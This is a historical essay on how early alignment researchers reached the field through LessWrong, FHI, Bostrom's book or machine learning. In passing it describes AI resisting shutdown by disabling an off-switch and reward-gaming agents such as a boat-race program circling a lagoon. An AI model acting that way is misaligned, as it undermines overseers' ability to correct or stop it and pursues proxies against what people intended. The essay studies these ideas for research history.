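Most machine learning researchers scoffed at the risk. Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there still considered it eccentric that the company's mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can generalise about as well as people can). These researchers had excellent training, and their company's co-founder Shane Legg had been an early LessWrong commenter. If they still did not take the idea seriously in 2018, technical ability was not enough to lead people to alignment in 2010.

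Ngo also compares two ways of recruiting. Bostrom's book and a series of conferences made AI risk a respectable topic and brought in prominent people, among them Elon Musk, who went on to found OpenAI with Sam Altman and others. Ngo considers an "open" AGI project close to the opposite of what the early rationalists wanted. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had no prestige, but he thinks it was much better at recruiting people "who could think clearly about alignment".

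That last claim is hard to test because the people Ngo considers clear thinkers about alignment are largely those who think about it as the early community did. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners that MIRI pursued, and acknowledges that readers could see him as promoting his own field. In his favour, he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. His comparison of fan fiction with outreach to Silicon Valley also leaves out doctoral programmes, so it does not show how the community compared with universities.

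Christiano is stronger evidence that LessWrong matters to the history of the field, and would be enough even if it had produced no other researcher. Ngo thinks Christiano's public writing contains the main arguments that turned alignment researchers towards systems built by ordinary machine learning. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly very capable AI would arrive, and Ngo thinks events have supported Christiano. In 2021 Christiano still thought he could state Yudkowsky's view of alignment about as well as anyone outside MIRI. He could hardly have revised that view so thoroughly if he had come to alignment without knowing it.

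Ngo gives the route some praise, but he spends most of his series arguing that alignment researchers, including Christiano, did a great deal to speed up the technology they feared.

### Would they have come anyway?

LessWrong may have recruited people who could already do the work and might well have found the subject by themselves. Christiano was studying theoretical computer science and Taylor was at Stanford. Nonlinear's interviewees John Wentworth, Justin Shovelain and William Saunders also got most of their technical skills elsewhere. MIRI (2017) announced two research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics at Waterloo and done research in logic there.

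Herreshoff had been doing technical work for the Singularity Institute by 2011, so MIRI was rehiring one of its earliest contributors. Eisenstat had also worked with MIRI before he joined. Google also employed Soares, Slepnev and Barasz, but it probably did little to interest any of them in AI risk. It hired many people who were good at mathematics, as did other employers that could.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who started blogging in 2005, told Filan (2023) that he had been interacting with Yudkowsky's circle since the very beginning. They read one another's blogs, and he knew that they considered AI risk overwhelmingly important. He also had ample mathematical training, but he didn't take up AI safety research until 2022, when he went to OpenAI. His case counts against the idea that people with the right training would find their own way to the problem. It counts almost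 as strongly against the idea that the essays were enough to recruit such people, since he had access to them for fifteen years.

Whether these researchers would have entered the field anyway depends largely on how long a delay one allows. Without LessWrong, Christiano would have been a doctoral student in learning theory when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and he could easily have read either. Soares had missed the subject for nine years, but he was looking for ways to save the world, and *Superintelligence*, a bestseller, would probably have reached him. For people like these, the site may have brought entry forward by two to six years, which is a large effect in a field of a dozen people but smaller than the accounts suggest.

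The argument is weaker for people who came for the mathematics. From 2014 on, they could have learned about the danger from several sources, but the LessWrong community had posed the problems of Löbian cooperation and tiling agents and was almost alone in discussing them. Without that community, someone like Slepnev would probably have found other mathematics he enjoyed and never worked on alignment. He also left quickly when the mathematics disappointed him. The people who depended most on LessWrong to enter the field may therefore have been among the least attached to its cause.

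### Readers who stayed readers

The great majority of LessWrong's readers never did alignment research. The site's 2013 survey included 468 effective altruists, and in 2017 there were roughly thirty full-time technical alignment researchers. Even if all of those researchers had been among the 468, more than nine in ten of the 468 would have done something else. The real share was higher, because some of the researchers were certainly not in that group, and the survey didn't reach every reader.

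One woman who read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 said she disliked the idea of spending money on AI risk because she was committed to global health and did not want the competition. Giving money to MIRI seemed to be the only way to help, and she did not understand its work. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys". Little of this had to do with whether the argument about AI risk was correct, and she later came to care about the risk.

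Another reader, commenting on *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, had read Kurzweil on the future of technology at about the age when Soares decided to save the world. She concluded that the world might get much worse or much better and that she could not affect the outcome, so she learned generally useful skills and became a nurse. LessWrong had since partly persuaded her that she ought to want to save the world. Robin Hanson of Overcoming Bias debated Yudkowsky at length on how AI would develop but remained an economist.

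Such people are hard to count because they had little reason to write about how they got started. Several readers commented under Soares's posts that he had encouraged them to study too, and one was already working through a different set of mathematics books. It is unclear whether any of them reached a workshop. In October 2019 a LessWrong user asked whether it was harder to become a MIRI mathematician than it had been in 2013. It probably was, because MIRI's workshops had far more places that year than MIRI had jobs to fill.

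## Researchers who came through the Future of Humanity Institute or Superintelligence

FHI and *Superintelligence* influenced the field in different ways, though people often treat them as one influence and credit it to Oxford or to Bostrom. FHI mostly hired people who already cared about AI risk. It had about 40 staff at its peak, most of whom worked on something other than alignment. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, but the readers it persuaded had mostly heard of the risk somewhere else first.

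FHI had no alignment jobs in its early years. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that the three worked largely on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Anders Sandberg was one of them, and he warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. FHI's staff had discussed AI risk for years, but it became a major research topic only around 2010. By then Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical AI safety research.

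### How Armstrong and Evans arrived

Armstrong's career record is that of an academic who changed subjects. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Models of AI Safety*, he finished a mathematics doctorate at Oxford in 2006, moved to a research institute in Vienna, and from 2008 worked on computational biochemistry at InhibOx Molecular Research. Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, adds that he designed faster ways to compare molecules that might make useful drugs. Nothing in this record suggests an interest in AI before FHI hired him.

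Sandberg's footnotes include a 2010 FHI technical report by Armstrong, "Utility Indifference", from a year before he got the job. "Utility Indifference" proposes a way to make an AI indifferent to some event, such as someone switching it off. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if someone turns it off. It can then gain 10 points by disabling the switch. The proposal adds a correction to the score so that both outcomes are worth 10 points and the AI gains nothing by interfering. This is clearly alignment research, so Armstrong had started before his first full-time position. It is less clear where he met the idea. LessWrong was a year old by then, and FHI's members had been discussing AI risk for longer.

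Owain Evans's research subject barely changed as he moved into the field. He studied philosophy and mathematics at Columbia, completed a philosophy doctorate at MIT in 2015 with a thesis on statistical models of human preferences, and then became a postdoctoral researcher at FHI, according to *Owain Evans* on Kris Yotam's wiki. His CV, Evans (2020), lists a 2010 conference presentation on learning preferences and a $227,000 grant from 2015 for a project on inferring human values.

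Such work is difficult because people often act against their own wishes. A man who is trying to lose weight may still buy a doughnut whenever he passes the shop. A simple program would infer that he wants doughnuts and send him past the shop more often. A better one would compare several explanations by how well each predicts everything he does, including taking a longer way home some evenings to avoid the shop. It might then infer that he would rather not be tempted. A cognitive scientist could study this problem without thinking about AI risk, but an AI meant to pursue what people want would need to solve it too.

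Evans probably had AI risk in mind. A machine learning researcher who once interned for him believes Evans was the first person to go into AI largely out of fear of human extinction, a couple of years before the intern did the same in 2013. This account is second-hand, but it fits the other dates. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Evans at an FHI seminar in May 2012, three years before he finished his doctorate.

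The published book cannot have convinced Armstrong, who was doing alignment research four years before it came out, or Evans, who seems to have been worried roughly three years before. William Saunders and Ondrej Bajgar, the two people in Nonlinear's interviews who found their first positions at FHI, had also read about the idea before they got there. Four people are too few to generalise from, but none of them seems to have learned of the problem by taking a job at FHI.

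FHI also gets some credit for people who were only loosely attached to it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Jan Leike spent time there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough's book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy*, credits Paul Christiano in the same sentence as Leike. When Filan introduced Christiano in 2021, Christiano was still an FHI research associate but worked mainly at the Alignment Research Center. He had earlier ties to LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, so FHI was at most one of several places that helped him, and probably not the first.

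### Who Oxford would let FHI hire

Most of FHI's alignment researchers had doctorates, but this is weak evidence for an academic route into the field because the university required something close to a doctorate. Sandberg complains that the university's rules made it impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant postdoctoral researchers from elite universities. Academics from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels, and some candidates had to show they could produce work that outside academics would understand.

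Yudkowsky had left high school to teach himself. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but he would have been unlikely to get past one of its hiring panels. Even if Armstrong had become interested in AI risk entirely through the internet, he would have needed his doctorate in geometry to get the job.

In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Bostrom says he looked for "brainpower especially" and for people willing to work on problems that had no settled method, qualities that a doctorate does not guarantee. Sandberg recalls that many people applied for FHI's advertised jobs, but that they often seemed too attached to narrow topics. FHI gave new staff contracts of two or three years and renewed perhaps 30% of them. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, partly because the academic job market was not supplying the people it wanted.

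### The overlap with the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s, before FHI or LessWrong existed, Bostrom, later FHI's director, joined a small transhumanist mailing list called the Extropians. Its members included Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who often corresponded with Bostrom. Two future senior researchers at FHI also belonged to the list: Sandberg and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011.

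The two organisations stayed close. Robin Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias, was a research associate at FHI, and Sandberg counts the blog as part of the institute's outreach. LessWrong therefore grew out of a blog with an Oxford connection. Someone who found Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias in 2007 and went on to do alignment research would be partly right to credit either FHI or the community.

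Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI also wrote together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky co-wrote a paper on the ethics of AI. Armstrong wrote a short popular book, *Smarter Than Us*, at MIRI's request, according to Everand's *Stuart Armstrong*. In 2015 he joined Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky on a paper about how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper examined methods including Armstrong's utility indifference and concluded that no proposal so far had met all the requirements. Armstrong also worked with Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formerly of the Singularity Institute, on a model of how competition could push AI developers to neglect safety.

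This makes it hard to assign Armstrong's work to a camp. He held an Oxford fellowship, but his closest colleagues on questions like the off-switch were in Berkeley, and few Oxford philosophers would have had an opinion on such questions.

### What the book changed

*Superintelligence* combines several fairly simple claims. An AI could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. As Omohundro had argued, AIs with very different goals would still have reason to seek power. The step from human-level AI to something far more capable could be quick, leaving little time to correct mistakes. If all this is right, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the Earth into paperclips. It would understand that nobody wanted this, but that would not change its goal.

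Sandberg says FHI formalised existing discussions among people interested in AI safety, and he gives the first two claims as examples. Readers of LessWrong would have recognised most of the book's argument. Drafts had also circulated for years, so perhaps a few dozen insiders had felt most of the book's influence before it was published. FHI gave an early manuscript to people attending its January 2011 conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk, and a study group at the institute discussed chapters as Bostrom wrote them.

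It seems that people who came later rarely first learned about AI alignment from *Superintelligence*, but that the book often helped convince them. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey suggests this, and Alex Turner, Stephen Casper and perhaps Scott Emmons had come across the community before they read the book.

*Superintelligence* probably did change minds, though fewer than its readers think. By 2015, effective altruism groups often recommended it to new members who asked about AI. A member who read it while talking with people in the group for six months might well remember the book as what changed his mind, because a book is easier to name than thirty conversations. But the book also has a large part in Turner's account, which he wrote within about a year of the events.

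The book could also help people who had never read it get a first position. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Elon Musk publicly praised it, and Sam Altman called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk. Both helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and OpenAI later hired several alignment researchers. Musk and Altman had other reasons for starting the company, so it is hard to say how many of those jobs depended on Bostrom. Interviews would not reveal this effect, because a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017 would have no reason to mention a book that her employers had read.

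### The Wait But Why version

Many people encountered Bostrom's argument through two long posts by the blogger Tim Urban on Wait But Why. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the posts as "highly informal" and largely a layperson's attempt to summarise *Superintelligence*. GiveWell did not agree with everything in them but recommended them to people who wanted something shorter and more accessible than the book. Readers who followed this advice had probably heard of the risk already, since they were reading GiveWell's page about it.

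Others, including Bajgar and a few respondents to the 2020 survey, read the posts first. They owe a good deal to Bostrom, but they had not read a philosopher weighing objections at length, and they may not have noticed that an Oxford professor was involved. If they became worried anyway, the argument persuaded them without the help of Oxford's reputation. Bajgar's case is a little different, because he became convinced at AI conferences.

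### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico between AI researchers and people who had worried about AI for years. Several FHI members attended. Many well-known machine learning researchers then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to grant to researchers. FHI and MIRI each spent about $1 million a year at the time, so this was enough to run both for five years.

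In *The AI Wars*, a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this "all changed quickly". She credited the conference, the book, the open letters and the new funding. She was writing for the organisation that had held the conference, and later in the article she wrote, more cautiously, that many researchers still weren't worried.

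Her report of a symposium that December shows that people could accept the cause without joining it. Andrew Ng compared concern about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. He was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and argued for starting work early. Legg had been an early commenter on LessWrong, so he knew about the subject before 2015.

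Statements from academics about whether the Puerto Rico conference changed their own work are hard to find. GiveWell staff attended and wrote about it the following August. They already knew the arguments and had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists showed so little interest, but paused that work when they heard about the conference. They also hoped to hear sophisticated arguments that the risk was not worth preparing for, and found the objections they had come across largely unconvincing. The conference seems to have removed a doubt about a view they already leaned toward.

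GiveWell found the letter important too, though it could not tell what the signatories had meant, because loss of control over advanced AI was only one of many topics in the accompanying research agenda. If the signatories thought this problem deserved research, GiveWell saw a reason to take it more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the risk were neglecting it, which GiveWell also took as a reason for concern. Each inference is reasonable, but together they mean that GiveWell would have become more concerned whether or not the academics had been persuaded, so its reaction is poor evidence that they were.

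The grants that followed could draw in researchers who had not changed their minds. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals on keeping control of advanced AI, but also on proving that software meets its specification, security, the law of autonomous vehicles and labour markets. A computer scientist who already worked on verification could apply without changing subject. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round, so a good part of the money went to people already in the field.

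### Was this an academic route?

One argument for counting the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as an academic route into the field is that it was based at Oxford. Brian Christian travelled there many times to interview people for *The Alignment Problem*, his book on the field. AI safety was then "just being born", he says in the University of Oxford's *Brian Christian*. FHI's members also published in journals, and students could cite them without embarrassment.

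But the rest of the university contributed little to what they thought about AI. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of the institute. Sandberg lists credentials and mainstream acceptance among the things FHI gave little attention to. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom imagines FHI as a don by day and a superhero by night, whose costume goes unnoticed among the academic gowns. Oxford mainly gave FHI a place to work on strange questions without being laughed at, and the poem, though a joke, gives a fair idea of that.

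But Bostrom did more than bring Yudkowsky's ideas into a university. He had studied AI as an undergraduate and then computational neuroscience. In 1997, three years before the Singularity Institute existed, he wrote a paper estimating that computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024. He and Yudkowsky developed their views in correspondence, and by 2014 either would have found it hard to say exactly which parts were his. The interest in AI risk came from a community that both belonged to and that Bostrom had helped build.

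Someone who prefers the academic account can accept all this and still argue that an idea's origin matters less than what makes people believe it. The argument for AI risk had been online for years and most academics had ignored it, but a careful book from Oxford University Press was harder to ignore. GiveWell's behaviour partly supports this view. Its staff had known the argument for AI risk since at least 2011, when Holden Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute, and they called *Superintelligence* the most detailed case for this kind of risk, though they did not endorse all of it.

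GiveWell's staff went to Bostrom for a detailed argument, but took reassurance from the machine learning researchers who had signed an open letter. Machine learning researchers seem to have cared even less than GiveWell did that Bostrom was at Oxford. At the University of Montreal, *Superintelligence* set off a long dispute in which most of the machine learning researchers rejected its concerns. Sandberg remembers AI practitioners doubting that there was any real science in AI safety, and says this was one reason why FHI's members began to publish at AI conferences. In 2016 Armstrong returned to the off-switch with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, in a paper whose result machine learning researchers could check without having any opinion about superintelligence. Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard reinforcement learning algorithms already learn without coming to resist interruption,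 and that others need only a small change.

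## Researchers who came from machine learning

Most of the well-known researchers who came to alignment from machine learning already knew Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's arguments when they started. Some had read the arguments and disagreed, and at least one took up machine learning because he was already worried. Stuart Russell is the best example of someone who came to alignment through work within AI. Working with neural networks also changed several of these researchers' views, especially about how soon the danger might arise and what it would look like.

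### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger argued about *Superintelligence* as a master's student at the University of Montreal, where he is now a professor. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that in 2012 he learned about deep learning from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and realised that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He said he then went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry.

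Krueger entered Reed College in 2007 and met an admirer of Ray Kurzweil. Until then he had thought AI was science fiction, but the admirer convinced him that its creation would be the most important event in human history. Reed had no computer science department, so Krueger took whatever related courses he could find, and concluded that nobody in the field knew how to build real AI. During a summer of neuroscience research in 2009, he heard a professor give a five-minute talk on neural networks. Krueger liked the idea, but the professor ended by saying that neural networks didn't work.

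Late in 2012 Krueger was giving up on becoming a professional musician and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects. He had signed up for about a dozen online courses and settled on Hinton's out of curiosity. Hinton's group had just won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, but Krueger was more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it included invented words that looked real. Before the course he had thought human-level AI was probably a century away, but he now thought it was a couple of decades away. Within an afternoon he had decided to join a deep learning group.

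He already had reasons to expect trouble. He thought competition made people spend money on status symbols instead of saving lives, and that it could lead them to replace themselves with AI bit by bit. He also knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were making similar arguments, which he thought were pretty good. He wasn't convinced that a superintelligent AI would necessarily want to take over, but he could imagine people recklessly or negligently building one that did.

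Krueger entered machine learning because he was already worried about AI. He first took AI seriously because of a fellow student's transhumanism and worked out much of the danger himself, and Hinton's course made the concern urgent. His CV alone would suggest that he took the academic route, since it would show a master's degree in deep learning followed by work on safety.

Krueger, a former intern, believes Owain Evans was the first person to go into AI largely out of fear of human extinction. He counts himself as the second, and used to think he was the first. Yudkowsky would come before both of them if founding the Singularity Institute counts as going into AI. It is also hard for one person to know who was first. Carl Shulman wrote in 2011 that some people interested in the Institute's work were already in AI doctoral programmes, and one of them could have enrolled for the same reason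 as Krueger without telling anyone.

Krueger told few people himself at first. He had expected the Montreal researchers to have good answers, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it, though he has met some who welcome the replacement. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would probably eat the earth, and what happened after that was hard to predict. The others looked at him as if he were crazy.

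*Superintelligence* got these researchers talking mainly because it annoyed them. They considered the press coverage ignorant but felt they had to defend themselves in public, which meant discussing the subject. Bengio thought people were reading too much science fiction. He went on Radio-Canada to play down the concerns, then posted the interview to his group's mailing list with an article criticising the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

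Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research agenda attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He also thought more research would not be enough, because countries and companies competing for short-term gains would use powerful AI whatever the long-term risks. He considered political change a bigger priority. The thread had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Around the same time, Bengio argued in person that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

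The email was written at the time, so it is better evidence of what Krueger believed than the story about the drinks, which he admits he doesn't remember very well. It also links to LessWrong, where he had recently found a series of interviews with AI researchers, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, about their views on the risk. He recommended the interviews to his colleagues. The thread doesn't seem to have won many people over. Bengio softened fairly quickly, to the view that a few people should probably think about the problem while everyone else worked on more pressing ones, but he didn't become a leading advocate for reducing the risk until years later.

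### Amodei's two histories

Dario Amodei described becoming interested in AI safety through engineering problems in a 2016 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*. He had worked on speech recognition at the Chinese technology company Baidu, where a system trained on Americans speaking in quiet rooms was almost as good as a person but did terribly with other accents or background noise. He then moved to Google, whose photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He became interested in reinforcement learning, which people were starting to use to control physical equipment, and began looking for principled ways to stop such systems from doing harm.

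He mentioned Bostrom and Yudkowsky only later in the interview. He had known their work for a while and found it thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that people could build at the time.

Taken by itself, this is close to a pure academic route. But Amodei had been in touch with the people who became the effective altruism movement since long before he worked at Baidu. Amodei, in *My donation for 2009*, a guest post on GiveWell's blog from June 2010, introduced himself as a physics student at Princeton who had given to charities in poor countries since 2006. He found GiveWell in 2008 through an economics blog and gave $10,000 through it the following year. He has also signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of his income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

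None of this was about AI, and people who compared charities had not necessarily heard of the Singularity Institute. The later records are more relevant. GiveWell (2012) published notes of a conversation that December with eight people, including Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, though the list of names does not show what they discussed. In October 2013 Amodei met Yudkowsky to argue about MIRI's strategy. In the transcript MIRI released, Holden Karnofsky begins by explaining that he called the meeting because he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI, and they could not believe how bad its strategy was. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky and Amodei were once roommates.

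Amodei joined the machine learning community in late 2014 or early 2015, going by his estimate of how long he had been part of it. So he had argued with Yudkowsky in person about AI risk at least a year before the speech recognisers led him to care about it.

Amodei may have left MIRI out of his story to suit an audience of engineers. In an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines malevolently attacking their creators, or worried that talking about it would feed that fear. Omitting MIRI would have helped him with such researchers.

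But the 2013 meeting also gives a reason to believe him. Yudkowsky described an AI built to make people happy that measures its success by counting smiling faces and ends up filling the universe with them. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt found this whole class of failures implausible.

In 2017 Amodei described a small, harmless failure of the same kind to Wiblin. A program was learning to play a boat-racing game in which players earned points by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon with plenty of targets and circled there indefinitely without finishing the race. In both cases, the designers reward something easy to measure, and the system pursues it at the expense of what they wanted.

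His own work with neural networks had probably moved him towards Yudkowsky's view of how machines go wrong, but in 2017 he still rejected the claim that disaster was the default outcome. He thought it might be more likely than not that a way to make advanced AI safe would become clear as the technology got closer. He saw safety work as a precaution, like installing a fire alarm.

His objection to MIRI predated his work in machine learning. He took Murphy's law very seriously, and in the 2010 post he chose a vaccine charity over a tuberculosis charity that he thought might save more lives for the money, because the vaccine charity's work had fewer steps that could go wrong and he could check most of them. Seven years later he told Wiblin that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality, and that he was suspicious of any research without feedback from experiments. He would probably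 have disliked MIRI's methods even if he had never worked at Baidu.

People in the community knew about AI risk before Amodei had any professional reason to, and they probably introduced him to the idea. Machine learning seems to have made it a problem he thought he could work on. His case is therefore mixed, and it is unclear how worried he already was in 2013, when he took the time to argue with MIRI's founder about its strategy.

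The same connections existed within OpenAI's safety team. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. Amodei and Christiano had both taken part in GiveWell's 2012 conversation, as had Steinhardt. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came three and a half years later, and these three were among its six authors.

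### Russell's question

Stuart Russell took up the subject before it had a community. Chace writes in *Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks* that Russell had been thinking about the consequences of human-level AI for more than twenty years when he spoke in Cambridge in 2015. Russell's 1994 textbook, published six years before the Singularity Institute opened, ended with a chapter titled "What if we succeed?"

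In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell begins by asking why people do AI. He answers that they want to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and believe they can succeed, so they ought to have some idea of what happens next. He compares their attitude to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an email from a superior alien civilisation that plans to arrive in a few decades.

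Despite the chapter title, Russell spent most of those twenty years on other parts of AI. He was raising the question in public by August 2013, when he organised and chaired a panel at a major AI conference in Beijing. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, wrote later that month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the panellists had wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon instead of seeing the city, but the hall was full, and fuller than for many of the main lectures.

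The panelists argued about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. Bryson recalled that Russell wanted AI researchers to organise as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic. Bryson concluded that people at the engineering end of AI really cared about the topic. That may be too generous, because attending a ninety-minute panel takes much less commitment than spending years changing one's research. Krueger arrived in Montreal the same year and found that his colleagues had barely considered the question.

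Russell also describes a single moment of insight. While living in Paris on sabbatical, he was taking the Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that AI should support human experiences like this one. *AI and Uncertainty* dates this to a winter evening in 2014, while TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of a 2025 interview, dates it to 2013. If it was 2014, he had already chaired the panel. Either way, the idea was about what researchers should build instead, so it probably explains his later research better than it explains his concern.

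Russell knew about the community. The 2009 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig cites Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, and FHI's Anders Sandberg spoke on the Beijing panel. These contacts may have encouraged him to speak up, but he can't have got the question from them, because he had raised it in print by 1994. He drafted the January 2015 open letter and was the first to sign it, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). By then he was working closely with people from the older organisations.

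### Sorting the cases

Five other researchers often come up as examples of the machine learning route. Their affiliations and co-authors show much more about whom they knew than about what convinced them, so one good first-person account could move any of them to another group.

Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, a year before LessWrong opened, and later co-founded DeepMind. He was an early commenter on LessWrong, and in the site's interview series he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. He may have come to this view through his own theoretical work, his reading online, or both.

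Jan Leike wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He spent time at FHI, and in 2016 he published a paper on game theory with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. The next year he, Legg and a DeepMind colleague worked with Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown on training a program from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short video clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices and rewards the program accordingly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way after a person had spent about half an hour comparing clips. The work was ordinary machine learning, but at least four of its six authors had some earlier tie to LessWrong, FHI or effective altruism.

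Victoria Krakovna was already concerned about AI when she joined DeepMind, having co-founded the Future of Life Institute about two years earlier, in 2014, as a doctoral student in statistics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was Russell's doctoral student at Berkeley and worked with him on machines that learn what a person wants. He may have become interested in the way academics ordinarily do, by working on what interested his supervisor.

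Chris Olah's route into the field is the hardest to classify. Amodei told Wiblin that Olah never went to college and went straight to Google, where he had to do a lot to prove himself. At Google he worked on visualising what neural networks respond to. This work can interest people whether or not they fear AI, so it is not evidence of his motives, and he has no degree to suggest an academic route.

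| Researcher | Earlier contact with the community | Best placed as | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Knew Yudkowsky's work by 2009, but had raised the question in 1994 | Independent | Fairly |
| Hadfield-Menell | Through Russell, if at all | Independent | Not very |
| Krueger | A Kurzweil admirer in 2007, then arguments online | Mixed | Fairly |
| Amodei | GiveWell from 2008, Yudkowsky by 2013 | Mixed | Fairly |
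| Legg | LessWrong comments and interview | Mixed | Not very |
| Leike | FHI, and a paper with MIRI researchers | Mixed | Not very |
| Steinhardt | GiveWell conversation in 2012, MIRI meeting in 2013 | Community first | Not very |
| Krakovna | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Community first | Not very |
| Olah | Co-authors with community ties | Unclear | |

Of the researchers listed, only Russell is reasonably certain to have come to the problem independently. That is weak support for the view that machine learning researchers found their own way to it, but the list favours well-known people, and people became well known in this field partly by knowing one another. An engineer who started worrying in 2017 after a robot behaved strangely, and who never met anyone from MIRI, would be much less likely to appear on it.

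None of the four people in the mixed cases simply accepted the community's version of the problem. Krueger doubted that AI would necessarily seek power and worried more about competition between people. Amodei wanted experiments. Some of the four had read Yudkowsky and then pursued different work, so a count of his readers would wrongly class them as followers.

### What held academics back

The most common reason academics gave for staying away from alignment was probably that advanced AI was too distant. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is the best-known example. The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and heard researchers repeatedly insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Yet when they described their own work, problems of control, transparency and bias kept coming up. Some of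 them were already working on problems related to alignment but did not want to use the name.

Others accepted the problem but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Amodei met this view even at OpenAI. He told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many did not know whether anyone could work on it at that stage. When he and Christiano showed them an example, some were persuaded, while others replied that it was just machine learning and did not see how it connected to more advanced systems. This doubt is a more serious objection than Ng's, because it could be true even if advanced AI is close. Amodei answered that if he turned out to be wrong, he would be happy to have done some useful machine learning.

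Ridicule mattered too, at least to younger researchers. Krueger remembers people openly mocking him and accusing him of fear-mongering. He told the parliamentary committee that human extinction was taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they mentioned it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that academics' attitude was like the suspicion people feel towards somebody "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger's account is good evidence of how people treated him, but because he persisted and became a professor, it is weaker evidence of how effectively mockery drove others out of the subject.

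Supervisors had more direct power, because a doctoral student depends on them for funding, references and often a topic. One sceptical professor could keep several interested students out of the field for five years. Krueger recalls a period when professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. He says he had this conversation with students about half a dozen times at every conference, and that he had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. Hadfield-Menell, by contrast, had a supportive supervisor.

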